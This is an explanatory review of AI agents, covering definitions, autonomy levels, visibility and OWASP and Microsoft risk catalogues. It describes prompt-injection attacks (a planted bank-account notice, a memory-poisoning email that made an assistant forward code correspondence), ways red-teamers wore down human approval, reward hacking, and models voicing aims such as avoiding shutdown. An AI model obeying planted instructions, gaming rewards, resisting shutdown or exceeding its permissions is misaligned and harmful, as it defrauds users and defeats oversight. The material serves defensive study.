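# AI agents: catalogues of their risks, and proposals for making deployed agents visible and overseeing them

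## What is an AI agent, and who can see what it does?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world with little human direction. A chatbot that answers a question about flights to Lisbon is hardly an agent at all. A system that takes a request for a week in Lisbon, searches for flights, picks a hotel and pays for both is much more of one. Agents already on the market repair software, shop online, operate a computer through its screen and handle routine business processes. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, cite a survey of 1,993 companies that the consultancy McKinsey ran in mid-2025, in which 62% reported that they were at least experimenting with agents. (They add that figures of this kind are prone to hype, though the growth in interest is plain enough.)

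A chatbot usually causes harm through a person, such as someone who runs malicious code it wrote. An agent can break into a website directly, as Staufer and colleagues point out. Since 2023, researchers, security bodies and companies have catalogued the resulting risks and proposed ways to find out where agents are operating, record what they do and stop them.

### A model in a loop

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text (and often images) and produces text. A model alone cannot send an email or buy a ticket, so Chan, Ezell and colleagues do not count it as an agent in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An agent also needs *scaffolding*, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to plan and act.

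The scaffolding typically starts the loop by passing the model the user's goal, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and an input for it, such as a search query or a few lines of code. The scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives on the next turn. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the scaffolding reaches a limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the loop as *perceive, plan, act*. AutoGPT, an early open-source scaffold, had the model write its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and an action on every turn.

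An agent's tools can be web browsers, code interpreters, databases, file systems or other companies' services. The agent usually reaches them through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of memory: the text currently in front of the model, stores that last for one session, stores that persist for longer, and learned patterns of tool use. In its wider sense, "scaffolding" covers both the assembly of the agent before the first prompt and the part that runs afterwards, but *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses the word only for the assembly and calls the part that runs afterwards the "harness".

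An agent can also start another agent, called a *sub-agent*, to do part of its task. Setting one up takes little work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a coding system in which a sub-agent's specification consists of a name, a description and a set of instructions, and optionally a restricted tool list or a different model. The sub-agent does the reading and the trial and error, then returns a result. *Orchestral AI* (2026), which presents a framework for building agent systems, describes this as an advantage because the parent agent receives only the essential information, which leaves room in its limited context for the larger task.

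The parent agent's record holds a sub-agent's result but may hold none of the material behind it, which makes it harder to find out later what happened. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that methods for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent were lacking, and that stopping an agent might require stopping its sub-agents too.

### How much of an agent?

Definitions of "agent" differ from field to field, and a sharp line between agents and everything else has proved hard to draw. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, did not try to draw one. They treated *agency* as a matter of degree and named four characteristics that raise it, particularly in combination:

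- *Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how to do so.
- *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

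Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would take only the topic and do the searching and compiling itself, making the many small decisions the person would otherwise make. The user would no longer specify which papers were relevant, and might not be able to.

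No single characteristic is enough to give a system agency. A factory robot, for example, may run for weeks without an operator, so it is highly autonomous in the ordinary sense. But it affects only the product in front of it, and does so in the way its designers laid down, so Chan and colleagues do not regard it as having agency. They expected systems that scored higher on all four characteristics to cause more harm, including harm that is slow to appear or that falls on people nobody had considered.

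Some critics object that talk of AI agency is a myth that hides the people who build and deploy these systems. The 2023 paper shares this concern but defends the term as a way to counter the assumption that developers fully control what their systems do. Calling a system an agent in this sense does not imply that it is conscious, nor does it shift moral responsibility from humans to machines, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring even though the employee did the damage. The objection is much weaker against this narrow use of the term, though still fair against looser ones.

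Counting agents requires a threshold for what qualifies as one. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their index only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, had write access to a computer, chose its own tools, and could adapt to new tasks. They also required a minimum level of autonomy on the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

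### The user's role, from operator to observer

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces graded scales of automation back to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, then adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues. Those levels are defined by the user's role alone. The worked example uses the same model, tools and computer at every level, and the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

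| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand | Plans and drives the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share in parallel | Edits the plan, divides the work, takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and checks sources and directions with the user | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes, but cannot take over |
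| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a login screen or a consequential step | Supplies credentials, approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers the finished report, working around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

(The word "consultant" is a trap here. In an older scale that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the AI is the consultant and a human has to call on it.)

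Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. An agent that has to consult its user before each action has low autonomy, however capable it is, and even a weak agent can run unattended on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they say depends on what an agent has the means to do. A program that runs all day without supervision but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. This is a narrower sense of agency than the one in the 2023 paper, which includes freedom from human intervention among the characteristics of agency.

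The proposed test is less convincing than the scale. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a set score, and assigns a level based on how much involvement it needed. But an agent may fail the unaided round because its developer built it to wait for approval, or because it is not good enough at the task. The framework was meant to separate design from capability, and the score alone does not do this, though a record of what the user did in each round might.

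AI models' capabilities have grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news account of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Faisal cites the technology news outlet The Information, which puts that length at about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The week is how long the work would take a person, mostly by estimate, and is a poor guide to how long the agent itself runs. Models do worse where the work calls for judgment. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom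 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Visibility, and a purchase that goes wrong

If a user hands over a day's work at a time, somebody needs another way to know what the agent did. Chan and colleagues define *visibility* as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. This covers all agents in use, including those that a company such as a bank runs only for itself. Testing before release cannot provide this information, because users and deployers later connect an agent to new tools and give it new instructions.

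Three related terms are easy to confuse with visibility. *Transparency* is close to a synonym, and the 2024 paper prefers "visibility" mainly because its authors believed that word was somewhat more common in regulation. Staufer and colleagues, however, use transparency for what developers publish about their products. That distinction is worth keeping, because a company can publish a thorough safety report on its agent while nobody outside can tell whether the agent made a particular payment. *Explainability* is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a given output. *Oversight* is the ability of people or institutions to check, correct or stop an agent. Visibility helps with oversight but does not guarantee it, since the observer at level 5 may have a complete log and still be unable to correct a mistake without switching everything off.

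In a hypothetical case, a firm uses a purchasing agent that a software company runs as a service. An employee tells the agent to reorder supplies for under €2,000. The agent starts a sub-agent to compare suppliers, and the sub-agent opens a web page where a fraudster has planted a notice that the supplier has changed banks and payment must go to a new account. The sub-agent returns the best offer with the new account number. The agent places the order and sends the payment, which is within the limit, to the fraudster's account.

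This is a *prompt injection*, which is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. It can work because the model receives both the user's instructions and the contents of web pages as text, with no firm barrier between them. Here the agent that paid never read the page itself. It received only an account number from the page, in a summary from its sub-agent.

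The *user* is the person or group that instructs the agent, in this case the employee and the firm. Depending on the interface, the user might see every step at level 2 and a request to approve a normal-looking order at level 4.

A *tool or service provider* runs an outside system on which the agent acts. This story has at least two, the website's operator and the bank, and each sees only its own part. The operator has a record of a visit. The bank has a payment request with valid credentials, but it cannot tell that an agent sent the request unless something attached to it shows this. Neither has any reason to know about the €2,000 limit or the sub-agent.

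The *compute provider* supplies the hardware. It can notice very large deployments from the resources they use, but an agent placing a single order for supplies would not use enough to stand out.

A *developer* is whoever builds the model or the system around it, so the example may have two developers, the company that trained the model and the software company that wrote the scaffolding. Building a system does not by itself let a developer see how it is later used, but if the developer also serves the model to others, the text going into and out of the model passes through its machines.

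That leaves the *deployer*, which runs the agent and serves it to users. In the example this is the software company, and it has by far the fullest view. As Chan and colleagues note, a deployer can by default see the inputs and outputs of the agents it runs. If the company runs the sub-agent too, these include the page with the planted line. (If the firm had run a downloadable model on its own computers, there would be no outside deployer to ask.) But a deployer may choose not to collect or store the inputs, to protect its customers' privacy. In that case the firm can tell from its bank statement where the money went, but the deployer has no stored copy of the page to show why.

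## Which harms were expected to grow with agency?

The misdirected payment in the purchasing example is a single loss that the firm will discover when the real supplier asks for its money. Most of the harms in the first lists of risks from agents are much harder to notice. There were few agents to observe at the time, so these lists were based on reasoning about what would follow as systems acquired more of the properties that make a system an agent.

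### From characteristics to harms

Chan and colleagues wrote their 2023 paper for researchers on algorithmic fairness and accountability, who had long studied automated decisions in areas such as health care and the courts. They expected agents to cause many of the harms already known from that work, and they expected the four characteristics of agency (underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning) to make some of those harms worse.

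*Systemic and delayed harms* spread through a society or appear long after their cause. Their main source is long-term planning. A video recommender trained to maximise viewing over months can raise its score by changing what viewers like, whereas one trained to win the next click only has to predict what they already like. YouTube and other platforms had already deployed recommenders trained for long-term results, but the paper calls measuring such manipulation in practice an open problem. It also mentions a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped push up housing costs across the United States. This example supports the argument less well, because an algorithm that many landlords use could raise rents without planning ahead.

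*Collective disempowerment* is the loss of a community's capacity to decide how to govern itself. Underspecification and directness of impact make it possible, because an institution can hand over a whole function only to a system that works without detailed instructions and carries out its own decisions. A government might hand over tax policy in one step, or many groups might each delegate a little over time, none seeing enough risk to stop. Long-term planning makes the result hard to question, because explaining one decision does not explain the plan behind a series of them. Chan and colleagues cite the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that political authority loses legitimacy when people cannot know the reasons for its decisions.

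Power may also shift to the "coding elite", the paper's borrowed term for the software developers, executives, investors and professors who control much of the digital infrastructure. Systems that can run a business without close direction would extend that control to work that algorithms could not previously do. This again depends on underspecification and directness. The paper's other reason for expecting the shift is that the surest way to make systems more agentic was to train larger ones, which is expensive and so favours big companies.

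The last category, *harms yet to be identified*, rests mostly on goal-directedness. In the video game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score left the race course and drove in circles because this earned more points than finishing. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system achieves a high score in a way its designers did not intend. More capable models can be better at finding such loopholes. Some intermediate steps, such as acquiring money or avoiding shutdown, are also useful for many different goals. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that more training by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) could make a language model express such aims more often. Chan and colleagues rightly caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

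### Taking the person out of the loop

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) reorganised the subject around the removal of the human who used to stand between an AI system's output and its effect. Without that person, an agent can take several consequential actions before anyone notices, and the user's own skill no longer limits what the system can do. The paper describes five families of risk, without claiming that the list is complete, and links each to information needed to manage it.

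| Family | What agents add | What somebody would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | They can carry out a whole harmful task for people who lack the skills | How people use agents, which outside systems the agents reach, who the users are |
| Overreliance and disempowerment | They take over high-stakes work that users cannot check | How far people rely on agents, and whether this is justified |
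| Delayed and diffuse impacts | They pursue long-term goals in many places at once | Patterns of use over long periods and across fields |
| Multi-agent risks | They react to one another or share a weakness | How groups of agents interact |
| Sub-agents | They add points at which a task can fail | How often agents create other agents, and what those do |

Earlier AI tools could clone a voice for a scammer, who still had to run the scam. Malicious use is a worry because an agent could run the scam too, and because agents built for scientific research might help groups without expertise make biological or chemical weapons. Overreliance can develop without anyone intending harm. If legal agents become much cheaper and faster than lawyers, more people will use them, including people who know too little law to spot a mistake. The sub-agent category fits a little awkwardly in this list, since the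 paper describes sub-agents largely as magnifying the other risks.

Its most useful example is a hiring agent. A company tells the agent to keep finding and hiring the candidates who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens résumés, conducts interviews, makes the final decisions and later analyses how well the new employees perform. Because one system handles every stage, there is no person at any of them who might notice a bias. The agent's review of its own work is also limited, because it has performance data only for the people it hired. If it wrongly marks down candidates with gaps in their employment, the review may never show how well the rejected ones would have done.

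The harm is *delayed* because the effects of a hiring policy take years to appear. It is *diffuse* because it shows up most clearly across many cases. Suppose a group makes up a fifth of equally qualified applicants and each firm hires ten people a year. Even with fair selection, about one firm in nine would hire nobody from the group in a given year, so one firm's record proves little. A hundred such firms would hire a thousand people, about two hundred of them from the group. If the number were only fifty, chance could not explain it, but no single firm would have the figures to show this.

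### OpenAI's "agenticness"

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its own account in December 2023. In it, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, define *agenticness* by how far a system can reach complicated goals in complicated settings, adapting as it goes and needing little direct supervision. They divide this into four components:

- *Goal complexity* is how hard the system's goals would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals it can achieve.
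- *Environmental complexity* covers the settings in which it can succeed. A system that plays any board game expertly scores higher than one that plays only chess.
- *Adaptability* is how well it copes with the unexpected, as a human customer-service worker does better than a fixed set of rules.
- *Independent execution* is how far it can reliably achieve its goals without human help.

OpenAI's definition depends more on ability than the one from Chan and colleagues. A clumsy system can still act directly on the world, pursue an objective and plan ahead, and its clumsiness is part of the danger, yet that clumsiness lowers its score under OpenAI's definition. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from performance and generality, but a measure that includes the range of achievable goals seems hard to separate from generality. They regard agenticness as potentially helpful in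 itself and as an "impact multiplier" for AI as a whole.

They still expected indirect harms, including an adoption race. Suppose an agent writes code quickly but occasionally leaves a serious security flaw. A software company that believes its rival is using the agent without human review may feel it has to do the same, leaving both exposed to security flaws even if each would have preferred to go slower. Another indirect harm is correlated failure. A few employees can handle the exceptions when a lender's loan-approval chatbots fail on 1% of cases, but they would face the whole workload if a shared fault stopped every chatbot at once.

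Later writers have not settled on one set of properties. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) adopted the four from 2023, while *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also makes goal complexity central and suggests approximating it by the number of steps a task takes. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) collects attributes from 21 scholarly works, among them adaptability and coordination with other agents. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted*, wants a system to meet minimum requirements before it is called an agent, and then to be described along several dimensions. The choice of properties affects which harms a catalogue predicts, and it can also affect what people buy. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that using one vague label for both a helpful chatbot and a combat-ready swarm could lead the United States to deploy a system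 unfit for its task.

### The employee who cannot be paid or punished

Economists and lawyers have both studied how delegating work to other people goes wrong. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies their work to AI. Economic *principal-agent theory* concerns a principal who hands a task to an agent with different information and incentives. The common law of agency sets out the duties that such an agent owes. Kolt uses the law to analyze AI agents but does not argue that software is a legal agent. Under the standard American summary of agency law, software is not currently a legal agent.

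Kolt's running example is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user has not said which platform to use, what to sell or which marketing methods are off limits, so the agent needs discretion. The law expects a human agent to interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. An AI agent could be expected to do the same, but each question reduces the benefit of delegating.

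*Information asymmetry* arises before the work because the user may not know whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised job. It also arises afterwards, because the user can easily measure the profit but not whether the agent earned it ethically. Human agents have a duty to pass on relevant facts that they know or should know. Applying this duty to AI would require a way to establish what an AI agent "knows", which Kolt describes as an open scientific question.

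The comparison between AI agents and human employees is least exact for *loyalty*. Employees have their own interests, whereas Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence of self-interest in AI agents. But an agent without self-interest can still fail its user, for instance if its developer has it use confidential information for personalised marketing or to train new models. The user may not know about this conflict of interest.

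The law also usually lets a human agent appoint a subagent only if the principal appears to consent, or in an emergency when the principal is out of reach. In the purchasing example, a human buyer would have needed some sign of the firm's consent before appointing the subagent that read the fraudulent page. It is unclear whether an AI subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the human principal.

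The usual remedies for these problems work poorly for AI agents. Employers use bonuses and profit shares to align an employee's interests with their own, but an AI agent does not value money by default. A developer could try to make it value money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which a bonus would not fix. For example, a customer-service agent might misstate an unfamiliar policy because its training did not prepare it for the question.

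Enforcement has similar trouble. A principal can dismiss a human agent, courts can impose fines or prison, and other people can shun the offender. Fines and disgrace mean nothing to a system that cares about neither. Shutting an agent down is possible, but may be costly if it runs something important. Making it value its own freedom, so that punishment would deter it, could also give it a reason to resist shutdown. (Monitoring, the third traditional remedy, struggles with the speed and scale at which agents work.)

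Incentives still have some use. Reinforcement learning is a kind of incentive design, but the developer usually does it before anyone uses the agent, and the boat going round in circles shows how it can go wrong. Penalties also still work on people and companies. Kolt therefore proposes dividing liability among those who design, operate and use agents, making what agents do more visible, and giving more weight to third parties.

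### How far arguments from mechanism go

These works contain few observations of agents. Most of their evidence comes from related systems, such as recommenders, a game-playing program and the automated traders involved in the 2010 stock-market "flash crash". Kolt does cite several studies in which AI agents hacked websites on their own, as well as the early agent AutoGPT, which was not very reliable. The hiring agent and the million-dollar seller are hypothetical.

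An argument from mechanism can still show that a harm is possible and identify the conditions it needs. The hiring agent could do widespread damage unnoticed only if its criterion were faulty, many firms used it and nobody compared their records. A regulator or researcher could check each of these conditions. This is particularly valuable for delayed harms, because the damage may be hard to undo by the time there is proof.

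Such an argument cannot show how often the harm will occur or how large it will be, and sometimes it cannot even show the direction of the effect. Shavit and colleagues note that agents could make cyberattacks so cheap that human defenders could not keep up, or could make defence cheaper than attack, depending on which is easier to automate. A plausible mechanism also does not show that agency is the cause. Showing this would require comparing systems that do similar work with different degrees of agency. The 2023 paper suggested developing measures of agency for this purpose, and using small experiments and simulations before deployment. It also warned that finding no harm in such a test does not prove a system safe.

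Analogies are also limited to what the two cases share. Kolt's comparison works well for hidden information and vague instructions, which cause trouble whether the worker is a person or a program, but badly for pay and punishment, and Kolt makes that failure part of the argument.

### Does the word "agent" excuse people?

In their 2023 paper, Chan and colleagues answered several objections, and enough has happened since then to test their answers. One objection was that calling software an agent distracts from the people responsible for it. They replied that those people are still responsible, and they also wanted attention to go beyond individual developers to the commercial pressures on them.

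Air Canada soon tried the excuse that critics feared, arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2022 the chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking a full-fare flight. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay Moffatt $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, recounts the case and says there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with such a defence.

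A California law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Technology and business groups that opposed the bill had feared it would keep out relevant evidence. But according to the annotated text from ETO, a project that tracks AI laws, defendants may still present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

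The reply has held up in law so far, though a chatbot giving wrong information is a mild test of it. The critics were right that a company would try to blame its software. A harder problem is that several parties may be partly responsible. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have withheld permission to buy, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, which rules out blaming the agent but doesn't settle who pays.

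### Was the worry premature?

A second objection was that progress would be too slow to justify much concern. Systems in 2023 were poor at planning and at acting over long periods, and AI researchers had been too optimistic before. Chan and colleagues accepted these difficulties and predicted only that continued scaling would probably produce appreciably more agentic systems. They did not predict that systems far more agentic than those already in development would arrive soon.

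The objection underestimated the speed of technical progress. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that orders groceries and books flights through a web browser. METR has also measured rapid growth in the length of tasks that leading models can complete.

A commercial version of this objection was that unreliable systems would put buyers off. The 2023 paper argued that hype and investment would outweigh the failures. *What agentic AI is and does*, a report from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, partly supports this. Nearly half of respondents to a survey on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, used agents or planned to, even though developers saw room for improvement in security, privacy and accuracy. This suggests that known flaws have not kept people away, although the figure combines use with intention and programmers are probably not typical buyers.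 None of this shows that harm has grown at the same rate as use.

### Treating technology as destiny

The remaining objection was that studying the harms of increasingly agentic systems makes their arrival seem inevitable. That impression would weaken the case for regulating or stopping their developers and draw attention away from social causes of harm. Chan and colleagues replied that a person can campaign to ban a use of AI while also working to reduce its harm in case the campaign fails. They insisted that handing decisions to machines would be a collective human choice, and said careful wording could avoid suggesting otherwise.

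The logic is sound, but not everyone has worded it so carefully. Kolt writes that the question is no longer whether AI agents will become ubiquitous, but when. This forecast may prove right, but it is the kind of sentence the critics had in mind. The proposals have shifted too. The 2023 paper suggested agreeing on a threshold of agency above which systems could be banned from sectors such as energy, finance, health care and the military. Shavit and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues in their 2024 paper, concentrate on managing agents already in use.

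## Which attacks and failures do the security catalogues list?

A company that runs an agent needs to know how that particular agent could go wrong. Security engineers usually work this out through *threat modelling*. They draw a diagram of the system's parts and the data that passes between them, then mark the *trust boundaries*, where data or requests cross between things they control and things they do not. Finally, they ask how somebody could abuse each part and boundary, and how each could fail on its own.

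A diagram of the purchasing agent would show the main agent, its sub-agent, the payment tool, the firm's bank credentials and the suppliers' websites. The trust boundary between the sub-agent and the web is obvious, since anyone can write a web page. The sub-agent's report to the main agent is easier to overlook because it never leaves the system, but the account number in it came from outside.

A catalogue helps people who have never seen an attack on an agent and may not think of the right questions. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) advises developers to ask, for each category in the company's catalogue, whether it could occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it.

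### OWASP's ten risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, known as OWASP, is a community that publishes ranked lists of security risks in software. In December 2025 it released one for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*. According to OWASP (2025), the work took more than a year and drew on over 100 researchers, practitioners and organisations. They built on an earlier OWASP catalogue of threats to agents and consulted the public. A review board then assessed the list. Its members included people from the US standards institute NIST, the Alan Turing Institute and Microsoft's AI Red Team. (A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission in order to find weaknesses.)

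Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides from one of the project's leaders, explains each entry with an example:

1. *Agent goal hijack.* An attacker plants text that changes what the agent is working towards. A hidden instruction in an email thread can turn a request for a summary into a task of sending earlier messages and attachments to an outsider.
2. *Tool misuse and exploitation.* The agent uses a legitimate tool, within its permissions, in a harmful way. Told to clear out old records, it deletes current ones because an attacker's input has led it to class them as old.
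3. *Identity and privilege abuse.* The agent acts with more authority than it should have, often through credentials meant for another task. A powerful access token might leak from a coding agent to a minor agent that takes requests from outsiders.
4. *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities.* A tool, prompt or other component from a third party is malicious or faulty. Agents may load such components while they are running, so a check before launch can miss them.
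5. *Unexpected code execution.* The agent writes or runs dangerous code, for example after visiting a web page with an instruction to download a script.
6. *Memory and context poisoning.* False information or hidden instructions enter the material that the agent stores and reuses. They can affect its work weeks later.
7. *Insecure inter-agent communication.* Agents exchange messages without verifying who sent them or whether anyone altered them. An attacker can register a fake agent under a copied description and receive instructions meant for the real one.
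8. *Cascading failures.* One error spreads through connected agents. A security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting down parts of the network.
9. *Human-agent trust exploitation.* A person approves something harmful because the agent presents it with confidence.
10. *Rogue agents.* An agent departs from its purpose and carries on acting, whether because an attacker compromised it or because its behaviour drifted.

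The entries overlap because some describe how an attacker gets in, some how the attack works and some what it causes. For example, poisoning an agent's memory is one way to hijack its goal, and the damage often happens through a misused tool. A single attack can therefore involve several entries, so the number of entries that apply to an agent is a poor measure of how exposed it is.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that "these are not theoretical risks", but they name a real case for only six of the ten risks. They name none for privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. The list is therefore best read as expert judgement informed by incidents.

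A year later OWASP had not revised its agent list, and its page still offered the December 2025 edition. It did revise its older list for applications built on language models, and for that edition OWASP (2026) tested the experts' views against thousands of incidents. *Excessive agency*, giving a system more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs, moved up from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury, a security executive who sat on the agent list's review board, called it the risk for which expert judgement most clearly matches the incident record.

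The evidence on agents has grown too. The 2025 edition of OWASP's report on the state of agent security listed plausible threats, whereas the 2026 edition cites known software flaws, vendors' warnings and reports of breaches, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

### New failures, and old ones made worse

Microsoft's AI Red Team published its own catalogue in April 2025. The team began with failures it had found in the company's agents, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The team then refined the list with colleagues across Microsoft and interviewed outside developers.

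The catalogue sorts failures in two ways. A *security* failure is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. In other words, secrets get out, somebody tampers with the system, or it stops working. A *safety* failure harms users or society, for example by giving some people worse service than others. *Novel* failures occur only in agents, while *existing* ones also occur in other AI systems but become more likely or more serious in agents. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, list 27 failures in all:

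| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Six, including the takeover of an agent, the addition of a malicious one and the impersonation of a trusted one | Four, including unfair priorities among users and the loss of know-how in an organisation that relies on agents |
| Existing | Ten, including prompt injection, poisoned memory, excessive permissions and ways around human approval | Seven, including bias, false statements, misread instructions and emotional attachment to an agent |

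Prompt injection is in the "existing" row, but Bryan and colleagues call it potentially the most significant failure of all. Agents constantly take in outside material, and a successful injection can lead to many of the other failures. The six novel security failures, by contrast, mainly affect systems in which several agents work together.

### One email in an assistant's memory

Bryan and colleagues tested memory poisoning on an email assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The assistant could reply to a message, ignore it or notify the user, and it decided for itself what to save in its long-term memory. They sent it an email that looked like a routine work query but included an instruction to forward correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. They then sent 30 harmless emails. Ten of these called for a reply, and all ten concerned internal code.

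The attack succeeded in four of the ten cases. In the other six, the assistant did not check its memory before replying. The testers then changed its standing instructions to encourage it to check, and the attack's success rate rose above 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

With only ten emails, four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in eight to nearly three in four. The attack became more effective because the assistant was encouraged to consult its memory, which it has to do to be useful over weeks of work. Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside validation before anything enters the memory, and checking stored items again before the agent acts on them.

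### What a year of testing changed

Microsoft revised its catalogue in June 2026, after a year of red-team attacks on deployed agents, and added seven categories:

- tampered components from suppliers
- goal hijacking
- agents that falsely claim authority when dealing with other agents
- instructions hidden in what appears on a screen, aimed at agents that operate a computer visually
- data planted early in a session to skew later steps
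- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools
- disclosure of an agent's tools and internal rules

Unlike tampered components in ordinary software, a malicious plugin for an agent may contain only plain sentences that change what the agent does, leaving no malicious code for a scanner to find. MCP has also become a large target. In 2025, public registers listed 99 security flaws in software related to it.

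Bypassing human approval was the failure the red team exploited most consistently. Testers tired users with requests until the users approved them without reading, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. Prompt injection through outside content remained the most reliable entry point. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of the agent's design, which testers could often get by asking the agent. Microsoft says the year's findings confirmed some of its 2025 predictions and disproved others, but does not identify which in its announcement. It also describes frequencies only in phrases such as "very high", so outsiders cannot use the announcement to compare how often the failures occurred.

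### The purchase, category by category

The misdirected payment involves several of these categories in turn. It begins with a *planted instruction*, the fraudster's notice about a new bank account.

The *changed goal* is subtle because the agent still buys the right supplies at a good price, but the money goes to a different recipient. OWASP's first entry also covers this case. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises that entry as malicious content that alters an agent's "objectives or decision path". Microsoft's category of goal hijacking includes instructions that look like a legitimate part of the job.

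Next, the sub-agent reports the account number to the main agent. The message does come from the sub-agent, so verifying its sender would not help. But it doesn't record where the number came from, which Bryan and colleagues call loss of data provenance.

The *misused tool* is the payment function, which works exactly as its developers intended. The *borrowed privileges* belong to the firm. The fraudster has no access to the firm's bank account, but the agent does, and it uses that access for the fraudster's benefit. Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*. (OWASP's entry on privilege abuse fits only loosely, because the agent was supposed to be able to pay suppliers. It would fit better if the sub-agent, which only had to compare prices, had held the bank credentials as well.)

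The result is the *wrong payment*. If the agent also saved the new account number, its poisoned memory could misdirect next month's payment too. If an employee had to approve the payment, they might do so because of the agent's confident summary. Sotiropoulos illustrates misplaced human trust with nearly the same case, in which a finance worker approves a fraudulent payment to a supplier because the agent, drawing on a poisoned memory, reports that the payment meets company policy.

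Fixing one step can be enough to stop an attack. If the payment tool refused to pay any account that a person had not already confirmed with the supplier, the fraud would fail even though the planted notice had misled the agent.

### Thirteen models under attack

The strongest test of these threats so far is a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. Leading AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation collaborated on it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios.

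Each scenario started in the middle of an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the attacker control part of something the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action, such as marking an email about a critical deadline as read, and left no sign of it in its final reply, which may be all that a user looks at. A program usually checked for the action, and a language model scored the reply.

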